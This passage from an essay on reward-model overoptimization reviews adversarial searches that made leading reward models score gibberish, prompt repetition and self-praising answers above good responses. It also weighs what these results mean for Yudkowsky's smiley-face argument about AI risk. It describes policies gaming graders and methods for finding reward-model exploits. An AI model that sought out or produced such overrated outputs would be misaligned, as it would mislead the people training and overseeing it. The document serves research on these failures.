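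They printed only a handful of the longer texts, all from one reward model with 2 billion parameters, and other reward models may respond differently to the same kind of search. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used gradients to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition math problems. They tested three reward models that score individual steps. In one with 1.5 billion parameters, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The added tokens were mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", along with formatting. In a 7-billion-parameter version from the same developer, the best result was only 0.35, up from 0.29.

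In the third, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Tiwari and colleagues count this as resistance, but the search may simply have been poor, since 100 harmless tokens should have scored higher.

The greeting-card text is mostly readable even though nothing in the search favored readable text, which is some evidence that this reward model's high scores depend on recognizable words. But a stronger search might have found unreadable text with a higher score. Zhang, Huo and colleagues later found such text for other reward models (*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, 2026).

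## Gibberish that outscores good answers

The search that found "authentic Love" produced mostly readable text. Zhang and colleagues ran a different search against two other reward models and got strings of code fragments and foreign words that mean nothing together. Both reward models scored these strings far above good answers.

The main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.1, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe collecting 40 million comparisons, checking them with human labelers and language models, and training the model on a curated 26 million. It beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks, one of which tests whether style can outweigh correctness.

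### What the search found

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. They used a fixed substitution to replace the policy's tokens with unrelated ones before the reward model read each response. A policy normally starts out writing fluent text, and its later responses usually stay close to human language. The substitution removed this fluent starting point, so the search could move toward any pattern that the reward model overrated.

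They tried two substitutions, called A and B here, and tested each trained policy on 100 new prompts with eight responses per prompt. For comparison, they also scored some strings of random tokens and one GPT-5 answer to each prompt. The table gives average scores, with the share of responses that beat GPT-5's answer in brackets.

| | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
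| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random strings | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
| Search with substitution A | 33.64 (97.6%) | 16.86 (97.9%) |
| Search with substitution B | 43.78 (100%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

With substitution B, all 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based reward model. The average advantage was 26.3 points, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. The advantages on the Qwen-based model were smaller, at 8.7 and 6.7 points, but still correspond to odds of about 6,000 and 800 to one.

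One response to a prompt for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog repeats strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among punctuation marks and fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. When another prompt asked for the worst thing about being a graduate student, a response that repeats the Czech word for "everything" over and over scored 36.50, and GPT-5's answer scored 28.75.

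These responses are worthless, and nobody would take them for human writing. Whether the same responses would score as well with other prompts is less clear, because Zhang and colleagues don't report testing this. But the policy trained with substitution B succeeded on every new prompt, so much of what it learned probably works for any prompt.

The low scores for random strings rule out the explanation that the reward models give high scores to anything unfamiliar. Before training, the scrambled text from substitution B averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, lower than random tokens, and only nine of 800 responses beat GPT-5's answers. So the reward model scores most gibberish low but overrates a small share of it, which the search found.

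Nobody selected GPT-5's answers for their scores, so they are not the best-scoring good answers. A search restricted to sensible stories about a girl and her dog might find one that scores above 30.63. But it would have to score 13 points higher than that to match the gibberish, and a 13-point gap corresponds to odds of about 500,000 to one.

### High scores only near full length

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether short pieces of the gibberish score well. They cut off the responses that substitution A produced against the Llama-based model at intervals of 256 tokens. The shortest pieces had negative scores on average. Scores for longer pieces varied but stayed below GPT-5's average. The score was only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, then jumped above 30 at the full 2,048.

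Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high score depends on length. That may be right, but truncating a response also removes its ending, and the content of those last 256 tokens might matter. Removing 256 tokens from the beginning instead would help distinguish these explanations. Training also scored only complete responses, so it never rewarded the policy for making shorter pieces score well. They didn't report the truncation test for substitution B, so the strings that averaged 43.78 may behave differently.

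### Why ordinary training doesn't get there

A top reward model can score gibberish 26 points above a good answer. Chatbots trained against such models don't write gibberish, partly because of the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues showed that the best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference model's probability by exp(score/β). The two factors are easiest to compare in nats, where one nat is a difference of 1 in the natural logarithm of a probability.

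At β = 0.1, the advantage of 26.3 points is worth 263 nats. Now suppose that each of the 2,048 tokens in the gibberish is 10 nats less likely under the reference model than a token of fluent text. The string then costs 20,480 nats, so the best policy would practically never write it. The gain and the cost are equal when

β = 26.3 / 20,480 ≈ 0.0013

and the gibberish pays only if β is lower than that.

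The 10-nat figure is an assumption, but one measurement is close to it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for 133-token strings that the Starling reward model would score highly. Their highest-scoring string had a log probability of −1,339.7 under a Llama 2 chat model, or about 10 nats per token. Fluent text also has a negative log probability, so the gap between it and the string is somewhat less than 10 nats per token.

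Repetition could greatly reduce the penalty on the strings that Zhang and colleagues found, because a language model usually gives a high probability to a fragment that has already appeared several times in a row. If the average penalty, before multiplying by β, were 2 nats per token, the gibberish's higher reward would outweigh the penalty at any β below about 0.0064.

The calculation also compares one gibberish string with one good answer, but many other gibberish strings probably score about as well. The best policy's chance of writing gibberish is the sum of all their probabilities. If 500 of the tokens could each be any of 1,000 alternatives without lowering the score, that would add 500 × ln(1,000), or about 3,450 nats, and raise the break-even β from 0.0013 to about 0.0015. There are also many good answers, and counting them lowers β again.

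All these values are above 0.001, the common setting that GX-Chen and colleagues mention. At that setting, the 26.3-point advantage would offset 26,300 nats of KL divergence, more than the gibberish is assumed to require, so the best policy would write the gibberish. The exact figure again depends on the score scale, but something besides the KL penalty probably also keeps trained policies writing English.

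Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, roughly meaning that extreme errors are rare but not extremely rare. A policy can then raise its average score without limit by writing hugely overrated responses, but so rarely that its KL divergence stays close to zero. The quality of its responses ends up no better than at the start.

In one demonstration, researchers added an artificial bonus to a reward model's score based on how often a response used the word "the". Despite a KL penalty, the policy's responses filled up with "the", and the score rose above a billion.

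If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, weakening the KL penalty raises quality instead. The scores that Kwa and colleagues sampled from real reward models looked mostly light-tailed. Their best 133-token string scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's usual responses. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points, which is very little for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. But they think errors in real reward models probably depend on quality, so the favorable result may not apply. They also note that a stronger search might have found higher scores. The later search by Zhang and colleagues did find much higher ones, though against different reward models.

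Sampling is probably the more important protection, because no policy that starts from fluent text will write one of these 2,048-token strings by chance. A policy could reach one in small steps if each step raised the score, but most steps would probably lower it, since random strings and most shortened pieces of the gibberish scored well below GPT-5's answers.

Reinforcement learning may also favor solutions close to the starting model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that when many policies would solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to arrive at one with a small KL divergence from that model. This finding is about policies that all succeed, so it might not hold if a distant policy scored far higher.

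Some gibberish does turn up in ordinary training. Lambert's lecture slides list the word "JavaScript" repeated again and again as one of the signs of overoptimization in early chat models. This fits the calculation, because repeating a word takes a policy few nats after the first few times.

A model can also sample single stray tokens during training. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes responses in which a meaningless token, in one case a Tibetan one, interrupts otherwise coherent reasoning. The developers flagged rare tokens at least 2 nats less likely than a uniform random draw from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, a token at that threshold has a negative log-probability of about 14 nats, compared with thousands for a long string. The text after the stray token mostly ignores it, but if the response earns a reward for other reasons, training reinforces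 the whole response, including the stray token, even if the token did nothing to raise the score.

### Greeting cards or code

This search differed in almost every respect from the one by Christian and colleagues, which may explain why it ended in gibberish and theirs ended in greeting-card phrases.

| | Greeting-card phrases | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 2 billion parameters, based on Gemma 2 | 8 billion parameters, based on Llama 3.1 or Qwen3 |
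| Length of text | About 20 tokens | Up to 2,048 tokens |
| Starting point | A row of x's or a few sensible sentences | A policy's responses after the substitution |
| Search method | Replacing tokens in one text | Training a policy on 10,000 prompts |
| Where code-like text scored | At the bottom | At the top |

The reward models themselves may explain the contrast. They had different training data and base models, and the Gemma-based one may have been better at recognizing nonsense. But the Llama-based model also gave low scores to most gibberish, so the Gemma-based model's low scores for code in the earlier search don't rule out that it overrates some strings of code the search never reached.

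Length could matter in two ways. There are more than 10^10,000 possible strings of 2,048 Llama tokens, compared with 10^108 strings of 20 Gemma tokens, so there is far more room for rare errors among the longer strings. And if length caused the jump near the end of the gibberish, a search limited to 20 tokens could not have found anything like it.

The search methods also differ in which texts they can find. Replacing tokens in a single text can get stuck, while training a policy combines what works across many prompts and thousands of attempts. Kwa and colleagues also replaced tokens and found only a small gain in score, even though their text was several times longer than 20 tokens and their reward model had 7 billion parameters. This suggests that the method matters, but their reward model was also different.

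The starting point alone seems a less likely explanation, because the search began with a meaningless row of x's and still moved toward recognizable words.

No experiment has separated these explanations. Running both searches on both reward models, with texts of the same length, would be a good start.

### Readable answers that fool reward models

Some worthless text scores well without any substitution. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained policies to write responses that a target reward model scored high and another reward model scored low. The targets were three of the best reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the target scored the policy's response above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 examples for each method, and two language models judged a larger set.

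| Target | Example of what worked | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27B) | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron (70B) | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 (340B) | Leaving out punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had its own weakness, and responses that fooled one rarely fooled another. Even the largest was easy to fool. The 24% figure may be low partly because the responses also fooled the judge, which Bukharin and colleagues warn can happen with language-model judges.

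For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained other policies in the ordinary way, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. According to the human judgments, only 18% to 24% of attacks using these policies' responses succeeded. In a similar run with a gold reward model, the responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. So training for longer mostly failed to find badly overrated text, even when a policy could produce it. The researchers had to search for it deliberately, by rewarding disagreement between reward models.

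Their results show that a reward model can overrate text much closer to ordinary writing than strings of code, such as a response that repeats the prompt, which is readable but doesn't help the user. The results don't show what the highest-scoring text looks like, because the policies weren't meant to reach the highest possible score.

### Retraining against the exploits

Bukharin and colleagues then used such responses to repair reward models. They paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one and marked the ordinary one as better. This required no new human labels. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

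The repair also helped in ordinary training. Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before quality declined. The best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. Adding many more pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar to one another. The procedure needed about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. Bukharin and colleagues tested it on reward models with 8 billion parameters, not on the three large ones they had attacked.

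The search will miss a response if both reward models overrate it. Disagreement between the models is also informative only when it is large. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score among the adversarial responses, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses. This may be why penalizing disagreement during training, which other researchers have tried, slows overoptimization but doesn't prevent it.

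A failed attack also doesn't prove that no exploits remain. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of empty answer, their policies soon exploited another. The search by Bukharin and colleagues used no substitutions that would move it away from natural language, so a reward model that resists it could still give high scores to strings of code. Zhang and colleagues suggest retraining reward models on the gibberish they found but leave this to future work, so it is unknown whether a few rounds of retraining would remove the weakness or whether each new search would find different gibberish.

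## Do these outputs support the smiley-face argument?

For each of the seven cases, the table shows whether the text was recognizable, worthless and independent of the prompt, and how far the search could move from human writing.

| Case | Recognizable? | Worthless? | Prompt-independent? | How far could the search stray? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleading summaries and wedding parties | Yes | Mostly not | The template or subject, but not the details | Far, but from a fluent start |
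| Longer answers | Yes | Rarely | No | Not far in most runs, because of a KL penalty |
| Lists, bold text, overconfidence and flattery | Yes | Mainly when the answer was wrong | The habits, but not the answers | Not far, and many tests only compared ready-made answers |
| Goblins | Yes | No | Only the word | Probably not far |
| Near-empty answers | Mostly | Yes, or close to it | Often | Fairly far, but only to text the policy happened to sample |
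| Highest-scoring words | Single words yes, longer texts roughly | Hard to say | Partly | Anywhere, but within one token or about 20 |
| Gibberish | No | Yes | Probably | Very far, with no penalty and a scrambled start |

The text tends to be worse where the search was less constrained. This isn't a controlled comparison, though, because the cases differ in reward model, length and method. Researchers are also more likely to write up strange results than dull ones.

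Prompt-independence is the least informative of the three properties. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reports that even text-davinci-002, which OpenAI hadn't trained with RLHF, usually favored 97, 33 or 42 when asked for a random number up to 100.

One could conclude that these outputs support Yudkowsky's argument, count against it, or barely test it. The arguments below are mostly about other evidence, so applying them to these outputs takes some extrapolation.

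### The case that they support it

The best evidence for Yudkowsky's smiley-face argument is the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. A leading reward model scored it far above good answers, as the argument would lead one to expect. Many ways of scoring unfamiliar text fit the comparisons the model was trained on, and training produced one that people would reject.

On this view, padding and flattery are only the first exploits that training finds. A policy that starts from fluent text will produce an extra paragraph long before it produces a string of code. Readable exploits are then better evidence of where the search started than of what the reward model scores highest.

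Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a related argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares explained it on the podcast Clearer Thinking with an analogy to food. Our ancestors' enjoyment of sweet and fatty foods led them to eat healthily, but it stopped doing so once people invented fast food, Oreos and Doritos. By giving people more options, technology turned a small gap between what they enjoyed and what was good for them into a large one. Soares sums up the lesson as "You don't get what you train for," and expects something similar to happen to the helpfulness of today's AIs.

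The analogy fits padding well, because a mostly sensible preference for fuller answers led to needlessly long ones. It fits the gibberish less well, because people like Oreos for exaggerating qualities they already liked in food, but nobody has explained which quality of a good answer a string of "Enumeration" and "Concat" exaggerates. If it doesn't exaggerate any, a learned standard can fail in a stranger way than human taste did.

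This evidence also falls short of the book's conclusion that AIs will have "weird, strange, alien preferences" and pursue them to the point of human extinction. That conclusion is about what an AI will want, but the gibberish only shows what a reward model scores highly. A policy trained to get high scores may not end up wanting them, just as people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible, even though evolution selected for having them. The gibberish does support the narrower claim that a standard learned from a huge number of preference judgments can still rate something bizarre above anything good that anyone has tried.

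### The case that they count against it

Katja Grace, founder of the research project AI Impacts, gives the best argument on the other side in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She was answering Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out a single component could ruin the result. For example, an AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

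Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong. But networks trained on photographs generate faces with noses. Almost none of the faces on This Person Does Not Exist look obviously abnormal, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. She compares an adult who leaves out boredom when writing down human values from memory to a child who leaves out the nose when drawing a face from memory. A system that learns from lots of data should make smaller errors than these.

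She also doubts that small errors would be disastrous. People's values differ, and would probably still differ after a lot of reflection, so human values span a range. Letting an AI with values in that range decide the future would be no worse in expectation than letting some other person decide it. The reward models that scored "LOVE" and "freedom" highest are consistent with this argument, since two reasonable people could differ in the same way.

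Several other results also fit the view that a reward model is a slightly inaccurate copy of human taste. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues attacked gave random strings very low scores, so they had learned something about which text is worthless. Ordinary training rarely found badly overrated text, even when it ran for three times as long as was useful. When it did go wrong, it often produced text that exaggerated something people like, such as thoroughness or warmth.

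Soares was unimpressed by the faces and replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". The faces came from a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real photographs. In the argument that followed, one of Soares's critics set the generator's random inputs to zero, the center of their range, and got a normal face. Soares's defenders answered that this was only a typical face, whereas an AI that optimizes for a concept looks for the image that scores highest, in this case with the discriminator. They predicted that this image would look horrifying, but didn't report having made one.

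For language models, the reference model corresponds to the generator and the reward model to the discriminator. Reference models reliably write human-like text, as Grace would expect. But the gibberish doesn't look human, and it is close to a text version of the image Soares had in mind. The later evidence favors Soares on the narrow question of what happens when someone searches hard for a high score. Grace's defenders can still say that nobody makes faces by maximizing the discriminator's score, and that developers try not to train chatbots that way either.

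The discriminator in her example keeps learning throughout training, so it gets better at rejecting the generator's latest mistakes. The reward model in ordinary RLHF may stay fixed. One participant in the argument predicted that the images would turn strange if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued, and a policy trained against a fixed reward model is in the same position as that generator. The normal-looking faces are therefore better evidence for repeatedly retraining a reward model, as in Hibbard's revised proposal, than for trusting a fixed one.

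### The case that they test it poorly

The smiley-face argument is about an AI that can rearrange the galaxy, but these policies could only write text. They couldn't earn more reward by acquiring resources, or stop people from retraining them. *IABIED Book Review*, a forum post that summarizes the debate over the 2025 book, quotes the book's central claim that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone. Strange chatbot answers can't settle whether that claim is true, no matter how many are collected.

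Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, raises a deeper difficulty by distinguishing between using a grader to train an AI and building an AI whose goal is to get high grades. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Suppose an agent cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person would expect its plan to produce. Turner says this agent doesn't care about diamonds, and it has a reason to search for plans that the person overrates.

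He illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. In one version, the child comes to value hard work and good behavior. In the other, he values only his mother's evaluation of his plans, which he predicts with a mental model of her. At first the two children behave alike. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that plans involving the gym get slightly higher ratings. Much later, when he is far more intelligent, he finds that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes his model of her return a rating of ten million, while ordinary good plans get an eight or a nine.

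The gibberish looks a lot like the scribbles. Turner would probably not be surprised by it, since he doubts that anyone can build a grader that a determined search can't exploit, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds. But he also doubts that trained AIs must resemble the second child. Reward changes a policy's weights during training, and the resulting policy may write helpful answers without aiming at the score. In that case, the reward model's optimum matters only if training happens to reach it.

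So Turner accepts much of what the gibberish seems to show but rejects the idea that a capable AI must look for such inputs. The seven cases are evidence about graders, and tell us little about what a capable policy would look for after training. Grace makes a similar point about goals. She thinks an AI could behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, with business plans and forecasts, and never look for shocking new ways to raise profits. She adds that if very single-minded AIs tend to cause damage, customers have a reason to buy less single-minded ones.

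The cases may also come mostly from the easier part of the problem. Leo Gao, who led the 2022 study of overoptimization, discussed its limits online as leogao. He separated the reward model's own errors from the gap between what people intend and what labelers choose. In his summary of the study, he wrote that this gap "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty" of specifying the right goal. The gibberish has almost nothing to do with that gap, because any labeler would reject it. If Gao is right, the most striking result comes from a problem that people at least know how to detect.

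*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, argues that a main AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper supplies the training signal, as a reward model does. An exploit is also more likely if the main system understands its own situation, or has more ability and computing power to develop one. Most of the policies in these cases were small and found exploits by trial and error. One wrote "The response meets the rubric criteria", which could suggest that it understood how the judge worked, but it may only have been imitating phrases from its earlier training.

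### Did these searches reach the optimum?

Most of these outputs do not support the smiley-face argument, because optimization stopped short of the reward model's optimum. Researchers ended the run, a KL penalty limited how far the policy could change, or a length limit stopped it from writing more. Even the gibberish may not be the optimum. One of the two substitutions led to much higher scores than the other against the same reward model, so at least one search missed better-scoring text, and both may have. Nobody knows which long text any of these reward models scores highest.

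Grace's side could reply that what matters is where training stops, because people only see the text it reaches. That is fair for today's chatbots but less reassuring for later ones, because where training stops depends partly on how well the policy searches for high-reward text.

If a policy writes some exploit once in ten million responses, a training run that samples two million has about an 18% chance of encountering it. If the policy writes it once in 10²⁰ responses, the chance is practically zero unless earlier training makes the exploit more common. A policy that could work out what the grader overrates could write the exploit on purpose instead of by chance. The readable results from today's training may therefore reflect weak policies as much as sound reward models.

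Staying close to the reference model also doesn't guarantee that a policy has found few exploits. Gao warns that KL divergence is an unreliable measure of optimization when comparing different methods, since reinforcement learning uses much more of it than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. A commenter noticed that in his results, a policy trained with a KL penalty and one stopped early could be equally far from the starting model and have the same gold score but different proxy scores. Gao had no firm explanation but guessed that the penalized policy had taken many more training steps to reach that distance, and might have used them to exploit the proxy further. If so, a long run under a strict penalty can find exploits that a short run without one would miss, and readers might not notice because the text remains fluent.

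### Does it matter whether people can read the text?

The smiley-face argument requires only that the result be worthless, and a realistic result can be worthless. A realistic portrait of a stranger is no use to someone who asked for a picture of their grandmother. Both sides of the argument about faces nevertheless treated a human-looking result as a success. Soares asked for a maximally facelike image that looked human, and Grace pointed to faces with noses in the right place.

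"Thought Process:" is readable but useless. The self-praising answer to the physics question may be even better evidence for Yudkowsky, because the judge scored it above a more substantive answer. It also came from reinforcement learning on realistic questions, with no scrambled tokens. This case challenges the claim that ordinary training produces only harmless exaggerations of human taste. The regrading by Wang and colleagues suggests that the judge's instructions were largely responsible for the high score.

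The unreadability of these outputs is relevant to a different claim, that reward models inherit human concepts. If a reward model had fully learned what people mean by a good answer, a person should be able to see some appeal in the text it scores highest, but nobody can see any in the gibberish.

This makes it hard to apply Grace's idea of a single distance, d, between human values and an AI's. She argues that d shrinks with more data. The gibberish suggests that a reward model can be close to human judgment on ordinary answers and very far from it on other text. More data may shrink the distance on text like the training examples and do little elsewhere. The smiley-face argument therefore depends on how far the AI's options extend beyond the examples it learned from.

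### Would a better reward model have a better optimum?

A counting argument suggests that making reward models more accurate would hardly help, because a strong enough search has to find only one badly overrated string. There are more than 10^10,000 possible strings of 2,048 Llama tokens. If a reward model badly overrated one in 10^100 of them, there would be at least 10^9,900 such strings. Reducing the error rate by a factor of a million would still leave at least 10^9,894.

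This argument wrongly treats errors as if they were scattered at random. A network can learn a general rule, such as giving low scores to anything that isn't language, and correct almost all of these errors at once. Counting arguments have misled people about neural networks before. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky mocked the idea of getting a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Networks have since become very good at such games. A version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that used no search beat Pachi, a strong open-source Go program, in 85% of games. It had also practiced against itself, so its training wasn't quite the method Yudkowsky mocked, but the network had learned far more general patterns than one would expect from counting the possible positions.

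The evidence on reward models is mixed. Larger reward models withstood more optimization in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but Bukharin and colleagues' attack also worked on the largest one they tested. Retraining stopped their attack, though nobody has shown that it would stop every other kind of search.

Gao predicts that repeated rounds of RLHF will reduce failures on extreme text, where the usual connection between score and quality breaks down. He expects a smaller problem to remain: when scores contain random error, the highest-scoring text tends to be slightly worse than its score suggests. He also doubts that regularization, which includes penalties that favor simpler or more familiar solutions, can be a complete fix, because it fails when the simplest rule that fits the data is a bad one.

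One such rule is to predict whether a person would believe an answer is true, rather than whether it is true. This rule fits the labelers' choices at least as well as the truth does, and better where they made mistakes. A reward model that learned it perfectly wouldn't give high scores to strings of code, but it might give its highest score to an extremely persuasive answer that was false. Better reward models will therefore probably give their highest scores to text that looks more human, but that text won't necessarily be more valuable.

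Even if a model copied human judgment perfectly, the inputs it rated highest might be strange. Some participants in the debate over Grace's faces suspected that an image designed to activate a person's own face-recognition circuits as strongly as possible would look bizarre. If they are right, the strangeness comes from searching so hard, and even perfect accuracy on ordinary cases would not remove it. People mostly avoid this problem because they don't choose friends by searching for whatever most strongly activates the part of the brain that recognizes friends.

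### Does it help if the AI knows what people mean?

*Magical Categories* says that a person who sees a tiny molecular smiley face or a tiny realistic sculpture of a face knows at once that it isn't what they want to count as a smile. Years later, Turner bet in a comment under the essay that a language model would get this right, and the one he then asked did.

Another commenter replied that this was exactly what Yudkowsky would have predicted, since developers train language models to give answers that people rate highly, and people rate the right answer highly. This reply depends on the assumption that a language model is trying to get high ratings, which Turner rejects. We can ask which claim the test bears on without settling that dispute.

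In the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", because no training data can fully convey the boundary of a category like "good". Language models have learned many such boundaries from data, including the one in his example. This is only weak evidence against his claim, because a plain question in English is an easy test. The reward models that gave gibberish high scores would also have seemed sound if someone had tested them only on random strings.

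His defenders now put more weight on a different claim, that a powerful AI will know what we want and won't care. Turner's test doesn't address it. The earlier cases are informative because they show whether a model's knowledge affects the score, which is what matters here. The scores fully reflected what the models knew only after Sharma and colleagues asked for truthful answers and Wang and colleagues told their judge to look for evidence.

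Developers can therefore instruct the grader to use knowledge it already has, an option Yudkowsky's essay doesn't discuss. But Wang and colleagues had to discover what their policy was doing before they could write the better instructions. If the exploit had been harder to notice, the grader's knowledge would have gone unused.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders also argue that by the time an AI understands human values well, it will be too powerful for anyone to change its goals. Language models seem to count against this, since they can already discuss human values sensibly while developers can still retrain them. The defenders reply that people don't have a settled idea of what is good, so an AI that accurately predicts today's judgments would still not know what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think.

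### Are the mundane failures less dangerous?

The gibberish is the most extreme result and probably the easiest to deal with. A developer who saw it would never release the model, and a simple check of the text's probability under the reference model would catch most of it. Flattery is milder, but it got through OpenAI's tests and reached the public.

An exploit's danger seems to depend less on how strange it looks than on whether the people in charge would notice it. Persuasive wrong answers fooled the evaluators in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, but nonsense would not have fooled them.

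But most of the mundane failures did little damage. Padding wastes a reader's time, a stray mention of a goblin in a coding answer does even less harm, and OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model within days. Grace's side can reasonably say that imperfect AI will usually fail like this, with moderate faults that people notice and fix.

Faults are easier to fix when people can judge the results. Anyone can tell whether a picture shows a normal face, but far fewer people could tell whether a long scientific argument was sound or whether a plan to reorganize a company would work. As tasks get harder, producing something that only looks right may become much easier than doing the job, and training on people's approval would then favor outputs that only look right.

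The harm a single mistake can do also matters. An AI that makes a bad choice once in a million decisions would make about ten, on average, in ten million decisions, and the chance of it making none is roughly one in 22,000. Someone can delete ten bad pictures of faces, but the same error rate is unacceptable if any one bad choice could cause an irreversible disaster. A low rate of strange faces is therefore good evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept, but not that it would be safe to rely on them where one failure is too many.

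### What would change each side's mind?

Researchers could test Yudkowsky's argument by repeating the search by Zhang and colleagues, retraining the reward model on whatever gibberish it found, and continuing for many rounds. If several different search methods then found that the highest-scoring texts were all useful answers, and this held as the searches got stronger, people who think the outputs support Yudkowsky should become less confident, because it would be hard to maintain that a learned standard must have a worthless optimum. Another example of a chatbot padding its answers should not change anyone's mind.

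Grace expects that, if she is right, AIs trained to care about what specific people care about usually will, and their aims will be hard to tell apart from those people's aims. The opposite result would be an AI that learned from plenty of good data, seemed right in ordinary use, and made appalling choices once it had more options. The "Thought Process:" case comes close to a small version of this, but the judge was a prompted general language model that nobody had trained on human verdicts about those answers, so Grace could say that it had never learned the standard.

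The most useful experiment for testing Turner's disagreement with Yudkowsky would need a capable agent that could act as well as write. Researchers could train the agent with a reward model, tell it about an input that the reward model badly overrates, and give it the chance to produce that input against its users' wishes. If such agents regularly took the chance, that would support Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that pursues the score, but if they regularly ignored it and did the work, that would support Turner.

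Bad behavior in a test would be stronger evidence against Turner's view than good behavior would be against Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky's imagined AI pleases its programmers for as long as it is weak.
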